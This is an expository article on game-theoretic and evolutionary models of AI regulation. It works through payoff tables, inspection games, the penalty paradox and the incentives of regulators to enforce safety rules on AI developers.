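# The cost of enforcement and regulators' incentives to police unsafe AI development in game-theoretic models

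## The players, their choices and how the models work

Game-theoretic models of AI regulation describe mathematically how three groups affect one another's choices: the companies that develop AI systems, the people and firms that use those systems, and the regulators who are supposed to keep development safe. The models treat the regulator as a player with its own costs and rewards, so it may choose not to enforce the rules a legislature has passed.

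Enforcement costs money, and a regulator's income may not depend on whether it enforces. Whether this deters a regulator from enforcing depends on the sizes of the costs and rewards, so working it out takes a model.

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to each, and the payoff each receives under every combination of choices. The central game in this literature comes from *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), and several later papers reuse its payoffs. *Applied Mathematics and Computation* put the final version of the paper online in July 2025 and published it in January 2026.

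In the model by Alalawi and colleagues, each player has two options. A user adopts an AI system or stays out. A developer builds safely by complying with the rules, or builds unsafely to get to market faster. A regulator pays to monitor developers and enforce the rules properly, or remains passive, paying nothing and catching nobody. Alalawi and colleagues call the user's choice "trust", but they measure adoption, so a user who distrusts everyone involved but adopts anyway, because even a bad system is useful, counts as trusting.

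### Why modellers let regulators be self-interested

The case is clearest for private regulators. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that governments struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones fast enough for AI. They propose that governments set the outcomes they want, license private regulators to pursue them, and require AI companies to buy those regulators' services. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and would give private bodies the vast majority of the work, from technical standards to audits. Such delegation creates a principal-agent problem, because the government (the principal) wants safe AI, while the private regulator (the agent) wants a profit, and the government cannot easily see how thoroughly the regulator checks AI companies.

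In *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), a high-quality private regulator has to pay for evaluation tools and skilled staff, which may cost more than it can charge. In the paper's standard case, it makes a net loss of 1, while a low-quality regulator, which detects nothing, breaks even. Without some further incentive, private regulators choose low quality even where society would gain a great deal from high-quality ones.

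Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, suggest that a public agency's funding could rise with the use of AI, either through taxes on sales of AI products or because governments invest more in regulation as uptake grows. In both cases, the agency gains as much funding from the adoption of an unsafe system as from the adoption of a safe one.

A shortage of staff can also leave an agency passive, whatever its intentions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example from Indian data-protection law. Suppose compliance costs a company 10 crore rupees a year (a crore is ten million), and a breach that the regulator detects and punishes costs it 250 crore in penalties and 100 crore in lost reputation. The company should comply once the joint chance of a breach and a sanction exceeds 10/350, or about 3 per cent. The figures are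 illustrative, but with similar ones the penalties are ample and the weak point is the regulator's capacity to detect violations.

The standard models leave out any concern a regulator has for safety for its own sake, though many people may join regulators because they care about the job. Game theory allows for this motive, since a payoff can include anything a player values, and a regulator that had it would behave as if enforcement cost less. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) explicitly treats governments, and the regulators they appoint, as self-interested agents who act strategically. This is probably too harsh on some agencies, but it does show what a system of rules can achieve without relying on anyone's goodwill.

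### The payoffs

Nine symbols describe the whole game. The last column gives the values Alalawi and colleagues use in their main simulations. Buscemi and colleagues use the same values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Standard value |
|---|---|---|
| b_U | benefit to a user of adopting a safe system | 4 |
| ε | risk factor: the share of b_U that a user gets from an unsafe system, negative when the system does net harm | varies |
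| b_P | benefit to a developer when a user adopts its system | 4 |
| c_P | safety cost: the extra cost of building a safe system | 0.5 |
| u | penalty: what an unsafe developer loses when an enforcing regulator catches it | 1.5 |
| b_R | adoption revenue: the funding a regulator receives when a user adopts | 4 |
| c_R | enforcement cost: what a regulator pays to monitor and apply the rules properly, compared with doing nothing | 0.5 (cheap) or 5 (expensive) |
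| v | cost to the regulator of punishing a developer | 0.5 |
| b_fo | reward to a regulator for catching an unsafe developer | varies |

The last two symbols usually appear together as b_fo − v, the net reward for catching a violation. The risk factor is at most 1, where an unsafe system benefits the user as much as a safe one. Buscemi and colleagues try −0.1, where an unsafe system does slight net harm, and 0.2, where it is poor but still worth having. The units are arbitrary, so only the relative sizes of the values matter. The penalty is three times the safety cost, so a developer who expects both customers and an enforcing regulator does better by complying. When enforcement is expensive, it costs 5, which is more than the 4 gained from adoption.

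With two options for each of three players there are eight possible outcomes:

| User | Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adopts | safe | enforces | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R − c_R |
| adopts | safe | passive | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R |
| adopts | unsafe | enforces | εb_U | b_P − u | b_R − c_R − v + b_fo |
| adopts | unsafe | passive | εb_U | b_P | b_R |
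| stays out | safe | enforces | 0 | −c_P | −c_R |
| stays out | safe | passive | 0 | −c_P | 0 |
| stays out | unsafe | enforces | 0 | 0 | −c_R |
| stays out | unsafe | passive | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the user adopts, the developer is unsafe and the regulator enforces, the user gets a fraction ε of the normal benefit, or a loss if ε is negative. The developer earns 4 from the sale, avoids the safety cost and loses 1.5 to the penalty, which leaves 2.5. The regulator collects 4 in adoption revenue, pays the enforcement cost and 0.5 to punish the developer, and receives any reward the government offers for catching it. The regulator's total is 3 + b_fo if enforcement is cheap and −1.5 + b_fo if it is expensive.

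In the row where the user stays out although the developer is safe and the regulator enforces, both the developer and the regulator lose despite doing what the public would want. The developer has spent 0.5 on safety and sold nothing, and the regulator has spent c_R and received nothing.

The table contains some strong assumptions. An enforcing regulator catches every unsafe developer whose system is adopted, whereas Bova and colleagues allow even a good regulator to miss some. Enforcement also doesn't change a user's payoff from an unsafe system, so it protects users only by changing what developers build. If nobody adopts the system, an unsafe developer faces no penalty and the regulator earns no reward.

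Alalawi and colleagues start from a baseline without the reward (b_fo = 0), in which regulators always do better by staying passive. They then add the reward. They also study a variant with conditional trust, in which users adopt an AI system only if they know that the regulator enforces.

### Equilibrium

To predict behaviour from a payoff table, game theorists look first for a Nash equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) defines this as a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player has an incentive to change strategy alone. In a strict Nash equilibrium, any player who changes alone does worse.

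In the table, consider the case where the user adopts, the developer is safe and the regulator enforces. Switching to unsafe development would lower the developer's payoff from 3.5 to 2.5, and leaving would lower the user's from 4 to 0, so neither would switch. An equilibrium also requires the regulator to prefer its current choice, but it can save all of c_R by going passive.

Some games have no equilibrium in which every player settles on one action. In Matching Pennies, two people each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever the outcome, the loser would have won by showing the other side. An equilibrium exists if players can use a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. In this game, each player shows heads half the time. Tax inspection has the same structure, since if an office always audited the same firms,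 the rest would learn that they could cheat without being caught. "Enforce with probability 0.3" can mean that one regulator enforces 30 per cent of the time, or that 30 per cent of a population of regulators enforce. The second reading does not require any regulator to act at random.

### How strategies spread

Most of these models use evolutionary game theory, which is based on population shares. John Maynard Smith and George Price developed it in 1973 to explain contests between animals. In its social version, imitation replaces reproduction. People and organisations look at others in the same position and copy those who are doing better, so the modeller doesn't have to assume that every player is fully rational and fully informed.

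The usual equation for this process is the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share of the population grows when the strategy earns more than the population's average and shrinks when it earns less. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives a simple rule that produces this equation. Each player picks another at random and, if the other earned more, copies the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs.

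For the three-player game, let x be the share of users who adopt, y the share of developers who are safe and z the share of regulators who enforce. The equation for developers is then

dy/dt = y(1 − y) × (payoff of safe developers − payoff of unsafe developers).

Suppose that x = 0.8, y = 0.5 and z = 0.5. Both kinds of developer find a customer 80 per cent of the time, so they earn 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 on average. A safe developer always pays the safety cost of 0.5 and nets 2.7. An unsafe developer pays the penalty only when a user adopts and the regulator enforces, which happens 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent of the time, so it loses 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 on average and nets 2.6. Safe developers net 0.1 more, so their share, y, grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025. After a short step of 0.2 time units, y has risen from 0.5 to 0.505. If only 40 per cent of regulators enforced, the expected penalty would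 be 0.48, less than the safety cost, and the share of safe developers would shrink.

Users and regulators have equations of the same form, and all three equations run at once, so each group keeps changing the conditions the others face. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) applies this method to government regulators, AI enterprises and users. Other models give the regulator no choice to make. *Trust or Check?* (2026), for example, models repeated interactions between users and developers but does not include regulators as an evolving population.

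The idea of a population of regulators who copy one another suits a market of competing audit firms, and perhaps a set of national authorities that watch their neighbours. When there is only one agency, it has no peers to copy, so the equation is better read as describing how it gradually learns which choices benefit it most.

A state is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance, and not every equilibrium is stable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always earns more than cooperating. A population made up only of cooperators is an equilibrium because there is no defector to copy, but it is unstable because a single defector would earn more than the others, and they would start to copy it. A population of defectors is stable because a lone cooperator would earn less than the others, so none of them would copy it.

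The three-player game has eight "corners", where everyone in each group does the same thing. A corner is stable if a few deviators in any one group would earn strictly less than their peers, and unstable if they would earn more in even one group. Alalawi and colleagues test stability using the eigenvalues of a matrix of growth rates. At a corner, these eigenvalues are the gains from deviating, so all of them must be negative. A stable corner is therefore a strict Nash equilibrium. Some versions of the game have no stable corner, and behaviour can then cycle.

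### Small populations and chance

The replicator equations describe infinitely large populations in which chance plays no part. They also have no way to bring back a strategy that has died out, because nobody is left to imitate. Alalawi and colleagues therefore run a second version with 100 users, 100 developers and 100 regulators. At each step a randomly chosen player A compares itself with a random peer B and copies B with probability

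1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))),

where f_A and f_B are their average payoffs and β sets how strongly payoffs guide imitation. At β = 0 copying is a coin toss. The standard value is 0.1, which is not much higher: a player who sees a peer earning one full unit more copies it with a probability of only 52.5 per cent. Mistakes are common. Occasionally a player also "mutates", meaning that it tries a strategy at random without copying anyone.

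Three populations of 100 can be in 101 × 101 × 101 states, more than a million, which makes long-run outcomes hard to calculate. Veller and Hayward (2015), in *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games*, prove that the calculation can be simplified if mutations are rare enough that each new mutant either disappears or takes over its own population before the next one arises in any population. The system then spends nearly all its time at the eight corners, where each population is uniform, and only the jumps between them matter. While a mutant is spreading or dying out, the other two populations stay uniform, so the payoff gap between the mutant and its peers is constant and the chance of a takeover has an exact formula.

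Small advantages add up over many imitations. With β = 0.1 and 100 players, a lone mutant that earns one unit more than its peers takes over about 9.5 per cent of the time. A mutant with no advantage does so 1 per cent of the time, and one that earns a unit less does so about once in 200,000 attempts. These probabilities determine the stationary distribution, which is the share of time the system spends at each corner in the long run. If the share is 60 per cent for the corner where users adopt, developers are unsafe and regulators are passive, the system is there 60 per cent of the time, and there may be spells of enforcement in between. This does not mean that 60 per cent of regulators are passive at any given moment.

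## One regulator and one developer: how inspection cost sets the rate of violations

If users always adopt an AI system, the three-player game reduces to one between the developer and the regulator. The developer can save the safety cost by building unsafely, and the regulator can save the enforcement cost by not inspecting. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Early work on inspection games in the 1960s dealt with arms-control treaties, and later work covered tax returns, company accounts and environmental rules (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013, *Inspection and crime prevention*).

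The payoffs are those of Alalawi and colleagues in the four cases where the user adopts. With cheap enforcement (c_R = 0.5) and a net reward for a catch of 1.5, they are:

| | Regulator enforces | Regulator stays passive |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | developer 3.5, regulator 3.5 | developer 3.5, regulator 4 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | developer 2.5, regulator 5 | developer 4, regulator 4 |

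The regulator collects the adoption revenue of 4 in every cell, so that revenue doesn't affect whether it inspects. Inspecting lowers its payoff by 0.5 if the developer is safe and raises it by 1 if the developer is unsafe.

### The only equilibrium

None of the four cells is an equilibrium. An unsafe developer facing an enforcing regulator would rather comply (3.5 against 2.5). Once the developer complies, the regulator would rather be passive and save its money (4 against 3.5). Once the regulator is passive, the developer would rather be unsafe (4 against 3.5), and the regulator would then rather enforce again (5 against 4). The only equilibrium is therefore mixed.

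Let the violation rate w be the probability that the developer is unsafe (1 − y in the notation of the three-player game), and let the inspection rate z be the probability that the regulator enforces. An inspection costs c_R and brings in b_fo − v if there is a violation to catch. Compared with staying passive, the regulator gains on average

w(b_fo − v) − c_R.

If this were positive, the regulator would always inspect, the developer would always comply, and there would be nothing to catch. If it were negative, the regulator would never inspect and the developer would always violate, which would make inspections pay after all. Only zero is consistent, so

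w = c_R / (b_fo − v).

The developer's side works the same way. Building unsafely saves c_P and costs u with probability z, a gain of c_P − zu. This too must be zero, so

z = c_P / u.

The regulator's payoffs thus determine the developer's violation rate, and the developer's payoffs determine the regulator's inspection rate. With c_R = 0.5, a net reward of 1.5, c_P = 0.5 and u = 1.5, both rates are one third. About 11 per cent of systems are unsafe and caught, and about 22 per cent are unsafe and missed. The regulator's rewards exactly cover its costs, so its payoff is 4, the same as if it never inspected. Users still gain from adopting unless the harm from an unsafe system is more than twice the benefit of a safe one, so the assumption that they adopt is plausible.

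Changing one value at a time gives this:

| Change | Violation rate | Inspection rate | Enforcement spending per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.17 |
| halve the enforcement cost, to 0.25 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0.08 |
| double the net reward, to 3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0.17 |
| double the penalty, to 3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0.08 |
| halve the safety cost, to 0.25 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0.08 |

When inspections cost the regulator less, violations fall in proportion, even though the regulator inspects no more often. A developer who knows about the lower cost must violate less often, or the regulator would inspect all the time.

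The formulas hold only while c_P is less than u and c_R is less than the net reward. At c_R = 5 and a net reward of 1.5, the first formula would give a violation rate of 3.3, which is impossible. In that case an inspection costs the regulator more than the net reward even if the developer is certain to be unsafe, so the regulator never inspects and the developer always violates. The net reward must exceed 5 to make any inspection worthwhile, and must reach 15 to bring the violation rate back to one third.

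Real inspections also miss some violations. In the game that Kolokoltsov and colleagues set out, an inspection detects a violation only with probability λ. Including this here would divide both formulas by λ. If inspections find only half of all violations, both rates double to two thirds. Halving the detection probability therefore raises the violation rate as much as doubling the cost of an inspection.

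Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, find an equilibrium of the same form in AI training, where a solver model produces answers and an auditor model decides whether to check them. The auditor also incurs a penalty whenever it checks an answer that turns out to be fine. For a regulator, the equivalent might be a complaint from an innocent company about a needless investigation. If each such complaint lowers the regulator's payoff by F, the violation rate becomes (c_R + F) / (b_fo − v + F). With F = 0.5, the rate rises from one third to one half.

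### Why a larger penalty does not reduce violations

In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) proved that in a game between the police and the public, doubling the penalty halves inspections and does not change the rate of violations. The proof assumes only that people prefer to speed when police are absent and to obey the limit when police are present, and that the police prefer to enforce the limit when people break it and not to enforce it when they don't.

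Suppose the regulator inspects one third of the time and the penalty rises from 1.5 to 3. The expected penalty rises from 0.5 to 1, twice what a developer saves by being unsafe, so developers comply. Inspections now catch nobody but still cost the regulator 0.5 each, so it inspects less often. It has no reason to stop cutting back until the inspection rate falls to one sixth, where the expected penalty is again 0.5 and developers start violating again. In the new equilibrium, developers violate as often as before but the regulator catches fewer of them, so the share of systems that are unsafe and uncaught rises from 22 to 28 per cent.

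Tsebelis blames the usual intuition on what he calls the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who believed he was alone on his island. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as given, because the decision doesn't affect the weather. A driver who treats the chance of meeting a patrol the same way is making a mistake, because the police respond to how drivers behave.

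Rewarding good behaviour does no more to reduce violations than punishing bad behaviour. If a government paid half of each developer's safety cost, the regulator would inspect half as often and violations would stay at one third, as in the last row of the table. Tsebelis applies the argument to several cases, including regulated industries, and concludes that to change how often people break rules, "the payoffs to be modified are those of the monitoring agency". For AI, that means making enforcement cheaper or increasing the regulator's net reward for catching violations.

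The mathematical result is more robust than it looks. Tsebelis shows that the same rates emerge if the players are unsure of each other's payoffs, or if they gradually shift towards whichever actions have given them higher payoffs. His evidence from real crime is much weaker. He cites a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. But he also points out that legislators may toughen penalties because crime is rising, which could hide a real deterrent effect, so a failure to find an effect in such data is only weak evidence that there is none.

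Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, argued that neither harsher penalties nor better social conditions reduce crime. In Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), *Crime and Punishment*, Bianco objects that Tsebelis's one-shot game is the wrong model because the police and the public interact repeatedly. This objection has some force for AI, where a few large developers will deal with the same regulator for years and each side can build a reputation.

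The paradox also depends on who receives the fine. In the standard payoffs, the penalty hurts the developer but doesn't benefit the regulator. In the game of Kolokoltsov and colleagues, the inspector keeps the fine, so a larger fine gives the inspector more reason to inspect, and the equilibrium violation rate falls. Suppose an AI regulator's only reward for catching a violation is the penalty of 1.5, which costs 0.5 to impose. The net reward is 1 and the violation rate is one half. Doubling the penalty to 3 raises the net reward to 2.5 and cuts the violation rate to one fifth.

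### Becker's state and Tsebelis's police

The view that Tsebelis attacked goes back to Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, asks how much a society should spend on enforcement and how severely it should punish. Becker's offenders are ordinary people who break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. He reports that US police and courts cost more than $3 billion in 1965, and that spending on seven major felonies averaged about $500 per reported offence and $2,000 per arrest. The best policy minimises society's total loss, which includes both the harm from offences and the cost of catching and punishing offenders.

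In this framework the state, rather than the police, decides how much effort goes into enforcement, so higher penalties reduce violations. Suppose a regulator must inspect exactly a quarter of the time, and a developer saves 0.5 by being unsafe. With a penalty of 1.5, the developer expects to lose 0.375 if it violates, so it does. Raising the penalty to 3 raises the expected loss to 0.75, so the developer complies.

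A state that follows Becker's reasoning would also cut inspections after raising the penalty, because it can get the same deterrence for less money. With the penalty at 3, it could cut the inspection rate to just over one sixth, and no developer would violate, because safe building is strictly better at any rate above one sixth. The police in Tsebelis's model cut the rate to exactly one sixth, where developers are indifferent between safe and unsafe building, and a third of them violate. The practical question is whether anything can hold a regulator to the slightly higher rate when everyone is complying and each inspection looks like a waste of money.

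### What commitment changes

A regulator that can commit to an inspection rate in advance avoids the paradox. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) analyses an inspector who announces a rate and lets a verifiable random device decide when to inspect. The inspector commits to the same rate as in the ordinary equilibrium, but the other side now complies every time. At that rate the other side is indifferent between complying and violating, but the inspector can make it prefer compliance by inspecting slightly more often. The other side is no worse off under commitment, and in the AI game the developer earns 3.5 either way.

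With the standard values, a regulator bound to inspect just over one third of the time gets full compliance. The bill per developer is

c_R × c_P / u,

which comes to 0.17 when enforcement is cheap and 1.67 when it is expensive. No reward for catches is necessary, and none would ever fall due. A larger penalty now does what legislators hope for: doubling it halves the bill, to 0.08 or 0.83, and compliance stays complete.

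Commitment makes the biggest difference when enforcement is expensive. A regulator with c_R = 5 and a net reward of 1.5 never inspects if it cannot commit. If it could, it would be able to pay the inspection cost of 1.67 out of its adoption revenue of 4 and keep more than half. The inspections can be well worth this cost. If an unsafe system gives users a fifth of the normal benefit (ε = 0.2), making it safe is worth 3.2 to the user, which leaves a gain of about 1.03 after subtracting 0.5 for the developer's safety cost and 1.67 for inspections.

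Announcing an inspection policy achieves little unless the regulator is unable to abandon it. Tsebelis concludes that letting the police move first changes nothing, because if they patrolled more than the equilibrium rate, the public would stop offending and the police would then want to cut back. This holds for police who are free to cut back, but von Stengel's inspector is not. A legislature might bind a regulator with a statutory minimum number of inspections, a budget that the agency can spend only on inspections, or a public lottery that picks which companies to inspect.

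Arms-control specialists have worked with this idea for decades. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) assume that the inspector tells the other side its procedures in advance. Under reasonable assumptions, this leads the other side to behave legally, even where inspections can raise false alarms.

A fixed budget can undo some of the benefit, though. Von Stengel mainly studies an inspector with fewer inspections than periods, facing an opponent who can count the visits. In an example with two periods and one inspection, the opponent gains 1 from a successful violation and loses 1 if caught. The inspector does best to inspect in the first period with probability one third. If it commits to this, the opponent complies in the first period. In the second period, the opponent complies if the inspection is still available and violates if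 it has been used, so the chance of a violation is one in three. An AI regulator that can afford a set number of audits a year has the same problem if developers can see how many are left.

### When a reward for catches increases violations

A regulator that can induce full compliance by committing to an inspection rate may not want to. Von Stengel's result requires that the inspector prefer compliance to violation at the announced rate. This is a natural assumption in arms control, where even a detected violation means that the inspection regime has failed. But a regulator that depends on rewards for catching violations prefers violation to compliance.

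When enforcement costs are low and the net reward is 1.5, a regulator that commits to inspecting just over one third of the time makes every developer comply, but loses 0.17 per developer. If it commits to just under one third, every developer violates, and the regulator catches about a third of them and makes 0.33 per developer. A regulator that cares only about its own income therefore picks the lower rate, and violations are three times as common as in the game without commitment.

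Now suppose that each violation the regulator misses also costs it something, h, perhaps in public blame or in its staff's own regret. At the critical inspection rate, with cheap enforcement, the regulator prefers compliance only if

h > (b_fo − v) × c_P / (u − c_P).

The enforcement cost does not affect this choice, because the regulator pays for the same number of inspections either way. With the standard values, the regulator commits to the higher rate only if h exceeds 0.75, so a regulator with h = 1 does so and gets full compliance. If the government doubles the net reward to 3, hoping for tougher enforcement, the threshold rises to 1.5. The same regulator then does better by letting everyone violate and collecting the reward on a third of them, so violations rise from zero to 100 per cent.

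This perverse result arises only if the regulator can commit to an inspection rate before developers choose, sets that rate to serve its own interests, and receives a reward for catches that is large compared with its loss from missed violations. If the regulator cannot commit, a larger reward reduces violations. With h = 1, for example, doubling the net reward to 3 cuts the violation rate from one fifth to one eighth. A larger penalty also makes the perverse result less likely. With u = 3 and a net reward of 1.5, the threshold for h falls from 0.75 to 0.3.

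When enforcement costs 5 and the net reward is 1.5, this kind of harvesting would lose money on each catch, so the regulator's alternative to securing full compliance is to inspect nobody. It will commit to full compliance if h is more than 1.67, the cost of that compliance per developer. Without the power to commit, it would inspect only if h exceeded 3.5. A regulator with h between these two values cares enough about violations to prevent them but not enough to pursue them, so it acts only if it can commit.

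Most real agencies are probably only partly bound by their promises to inspect. A regulator that expects to be around for years may keep inspecting compliant companies because it expects violations to rise if it stops. *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) models one long-lived inspector facing a population of short-sighted potential offenders. Kolokoltsov and colleagues likewise study an inspector who considers how today's enforcement affects tomorrow's crime rate.

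### Do penalties matter again in small populations?

Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, argue that the penalty paradox arises partly from assuming infinitely many players. In an infinite population whose members learn by imitation, violations and inspections cycle around their equilibrium rates, and the average violation rate over a cycle is still c_R / (b_fo − v), whatever the penalty. In a finite population, chance can eliminate one of the behaviours.

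Ishikawa and Fontanari's main simulations have 1,000 citizens, who may commit crimes, and 100 inspectors. Half of the citizens start as offenders, and half of the inspectors start by inspecting. An inspection costs 1 and catching an offender earns a reward of 4, so the standard formula predicts a crime rate of one quarter. Players imitate more successful peers and never switch strategies at random, so each run ends with all the citizens behaving the same way and all the inspectors behaving the same way. The researchers ran every setting 100,000 times and counted how often crime died out.

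Crime nearly always vanished when the penalty was very large, and it also vanished when the penalty was barely larger than the gain from crime. Crime was most likely to take over when the penalty was intermediate. With a very large penalty, the crime rate swings so widely that it comes close to zero, where chance can eliminate the last offenders. With a very small penalty, the inspection rate swings close to 100 per cent. Chance then eliminates the last passive inspector, all the remaining inspectors inspect permanently, and crime dies out.

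It would be rash to set fines for AI companies on the basis of these results, because both routes to zero crime depend on a behaviour never returning once it has died out. A real regulator can stop inspecting at any time, and a real developer can think of cutting corners without having seen anyone do it. The model by Alalawi and colleagues allows for this by including mutations. The result for large penalties also depends on the simulation's copying rule, in which the chance of copying a more successful peer equals the difference in payoffs divided by the largest such difference in either group. A huge penalty therefore makes inspectors slow to change their behaviour, which Ishikawa and Fontanari say is why crime dies out in this case. A penalty of 10 did not reliably suppress crime, even when it was far larger than the gain from crime.

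When inspectors are very rare compared with citizens, they change their behaviour much faster than citizens do, and the outcome depends on how much crime there is at the start. Neither the penalty nor the gain from crime affects it. The threshold is the familiar ratio c_R / (b_fo − v). If crime starts below it, inspecting isn't worthwhile, so all the inspectors stop and every citizen ends up committing crime. If crime starts above it, all the inspectors inspect and crime disappears. With the AI game's standard values, the threshold is one third, so an industry that started with 20 per cent of its developers unsafe would end up entirely unsafe, and one that started at 50 per cent would end up entirely safe.

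This case fits frontier AI poorly, because there are only a few developers to watch. It better fits a small authority that oversees thousands of companies using AI in their products. Such an authority could be most at risk when compliance is good, because its inspections then find the least and look easiest to cut. Cheaper enforcement helps here too, since halving c_R lowers the threshold from one third to one sixth, and the industry that started at 20 per cent would then end up safe.

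## Why regulators stay passive, and what a reward for catches changes

In the three-player game, users can leave. If they all do, regulators catch no one and so earn no rewards, and developers face no penalties.

### Enforcement without a reward

An enforcing regulator always pays c_R. If it meets a user who adopts and a developer who is unsafe, which happens with probability x(1 − y), it also pays v to punish the developer. The adoption revenue arrives whether or not it enforces, so it cancels out. Without a reward, Alalawi and colleagues therefore find that enforcing, compared with staying passive, earns the regulator

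−c_R − x(1 − y)v.

Regulators who enforce earn less than passive ones for every x and y, so they gradually copy the passive ones. When the cost of enforcement is low, a regulator loses 0.5 by enforcing if every developer is safe. The loss is largest, at 1, if every developer is unsafe and everyone adopts, which is when the public most needs enforcement.

The penalty u does not appear in the expression, because it falls on developers and gives no benefit to the regulator that imposes it. Raising it from 1.5 to 1,500 would therefore not change how regulators behave. With an enforcement cost of c_R = 0.5 and half of regulators enforcing at the start, fewer than 1 per cent still enforce after 10 time units. Cutting the cost to 0.05 would slow the decline but not stop it.

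Regulators in this version do nothing to encourage adoption, even though adoption funds them, because users cannot tell which regulators enforce. A regulator that pays for proper monitoring therefore attracts no more users than one that doesn't. Alalawi and colleagues conclude that safe development and wide adoption cannot be achieved while diligent regulators look the same as those that cut corners.

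The result also depends on a regulator losing nothing when it misses a violation. If it loses h in blame for each miss, enforcing earns it −c_R + x(1 − y)(h − v), which can be positive if h exceeds c_R + v. This threshold is 1 when the enforcement cost is low and 5.5 when it is high. For an agency that expects a parliamentary inquiry after every failure, h might well be above 1. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* includes both direct benefits from regulating and losses from failing to regulate, and both push government regulators towards action. They still move towards inaction as the cost of regulating rises.

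### What passive regulators mean for users

Once fewer than a third of regulators enforce, the expected penalty is below the safety cost even if everyone adopts, and safe developers start to disappear. A user's gain from adopting is

b_U(y + ε(1 − y)),

which approaches εb_U as y falls to zero. If ε is positive, everyone ends up using unsafe systems. If ε is negative, nobody uses the technology at all. These are the only stable corners of the game without a reward, one for each sign of ε, and the system reaches them from any mixed starting point.

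The payoffs, with cheap enforcement, show who has a reason to complain:

| Outcome | User | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| everyone adopts, developers are safe, regulators enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| everyone adopts, developers are unsafe, regulators are passive (ε = 0.2) | 0.8 | 4 | 4 |
| nobody adopts, developers are unsafe, regulators are passive | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When an unsafe system is poor but still useful, users bear the whole loss. Developers and regulators are each 0.5 better off than under proper enforcement, so neither has a reason to press for change. When an unsafe system does net harm, everybody loses, including the regulators, who lose their funding when the users leave. But a single regulator that starts to enforce then would take on a cost of 0.5 and still have no income.

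A law that forced every regulator to enforce might not be enough to bring a harmful technology back into use. With ε = −0.1 and every regulator enforcing, developers gain from complying only if more than a third of users adopt, and users gain from adopting only if more than 9 per cent of developers are safe. If the market has already collapsed, neither condition holds, so neither group has reason to change. Enforcement would have to begin before users left, or something else would have to bring them back.

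### The threshold for enforcement

Now let the government pay b_fo for each unsafe developer that a regulator catches. The gain from enforcing becomes

−c_R + x(1 − y)(b_fo − v),

so enforcement pays only if

x(1 − y) > c_R / (b_fo − v).

The left side is the chance that a regulator meets an unsafe system in use. The right side is the ratio that set the violation rate in the game between one regulator and one developer. With a net reward of 1.5, enforcement pays once the unsafe share of developers exceeds these levels:

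| Enforcement cost | Everyone adopts | Half of users adopt | A quarter of users adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 13% | 27% |
| 0.25 | 17% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% | never |
| 1 | 67% | never | never |
| 5 | never | never | never |

At the standard low enforcement cost of 0.5, more than a third of developers must be unsafe before any regulator gains by enforcing, even if everyone adopts. At a cost of 5, as in the two-player game, no regulator enforces, however many developers are unsafe. A reward can change regulators' behaviour only if it exceeds c_R + v, the full cost of catching and punishing an unsafe developer. When enforcement costs 0.5, a reward of 0.9 leaves regulators as passive as no reward.

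Low adoption also discourages enforcement. If only 30 per cent of users have adopted the technology, a regulator with the standard low enforcement cost does better by staying passive even when every developer is unsafe, because most of its inspections would find a system that nobody uses, which earns the regulator no reward. A new technology would therefore get no enforcement until it had spread. A government that wanted earlier scrutiny would have to reward regulators for violations they find before release, a reward the standard payoffs do not include.

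### The enforcement cycle

Suppose that ε is positive, so users always gain by adopting and x rises towards 1. Suppose also that the net reward exceeds the enforcement cost and the penalty exceeds the safety cost. Then no corner is stable, just as no cell was an equilibrium in the two-player game. When developers violate the rules, regulators gain by enforcing them. Enforcement leads developers to comply, which makes enforcement unprofitable, so regulators stop enforcing and violations return.

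With everyone adopting, the whole process turns on two thresholds. Enforcement grows while fewer than two thirds of developers are safe and shrinks otherwise. Compliance grows while more than a third of regulators enforce and shrinks otherwise. If half of developers are safe and half of regulators enforce at the start, the system passes through these turning points and then repeats them:

| Turning point | Safe developers | Enforcing regulators |
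|---|---|---|
| enforcement is highest | 67% | 57% |
| compliance is highest | 86% | 33% |
| enforcement is lowest | 67% | 14% |
| compliance is lowest | 43% | 33% |

Compliance peaks when enforcement has fallen from 57 to 33 per cent and is still falling. An official who looked at the figures then would see fewer inspections and better behaviour, and might reasonably conclude that the inspections had been a waste of money. Over a full cycle, the correlation between enforcement and compliance is exactly zero, even though enforcement is the only thing that makes developers comply. Someone who compared years of strict and lax enforcement would find no effect unless they allowed for the delay between enforcement and compliance.

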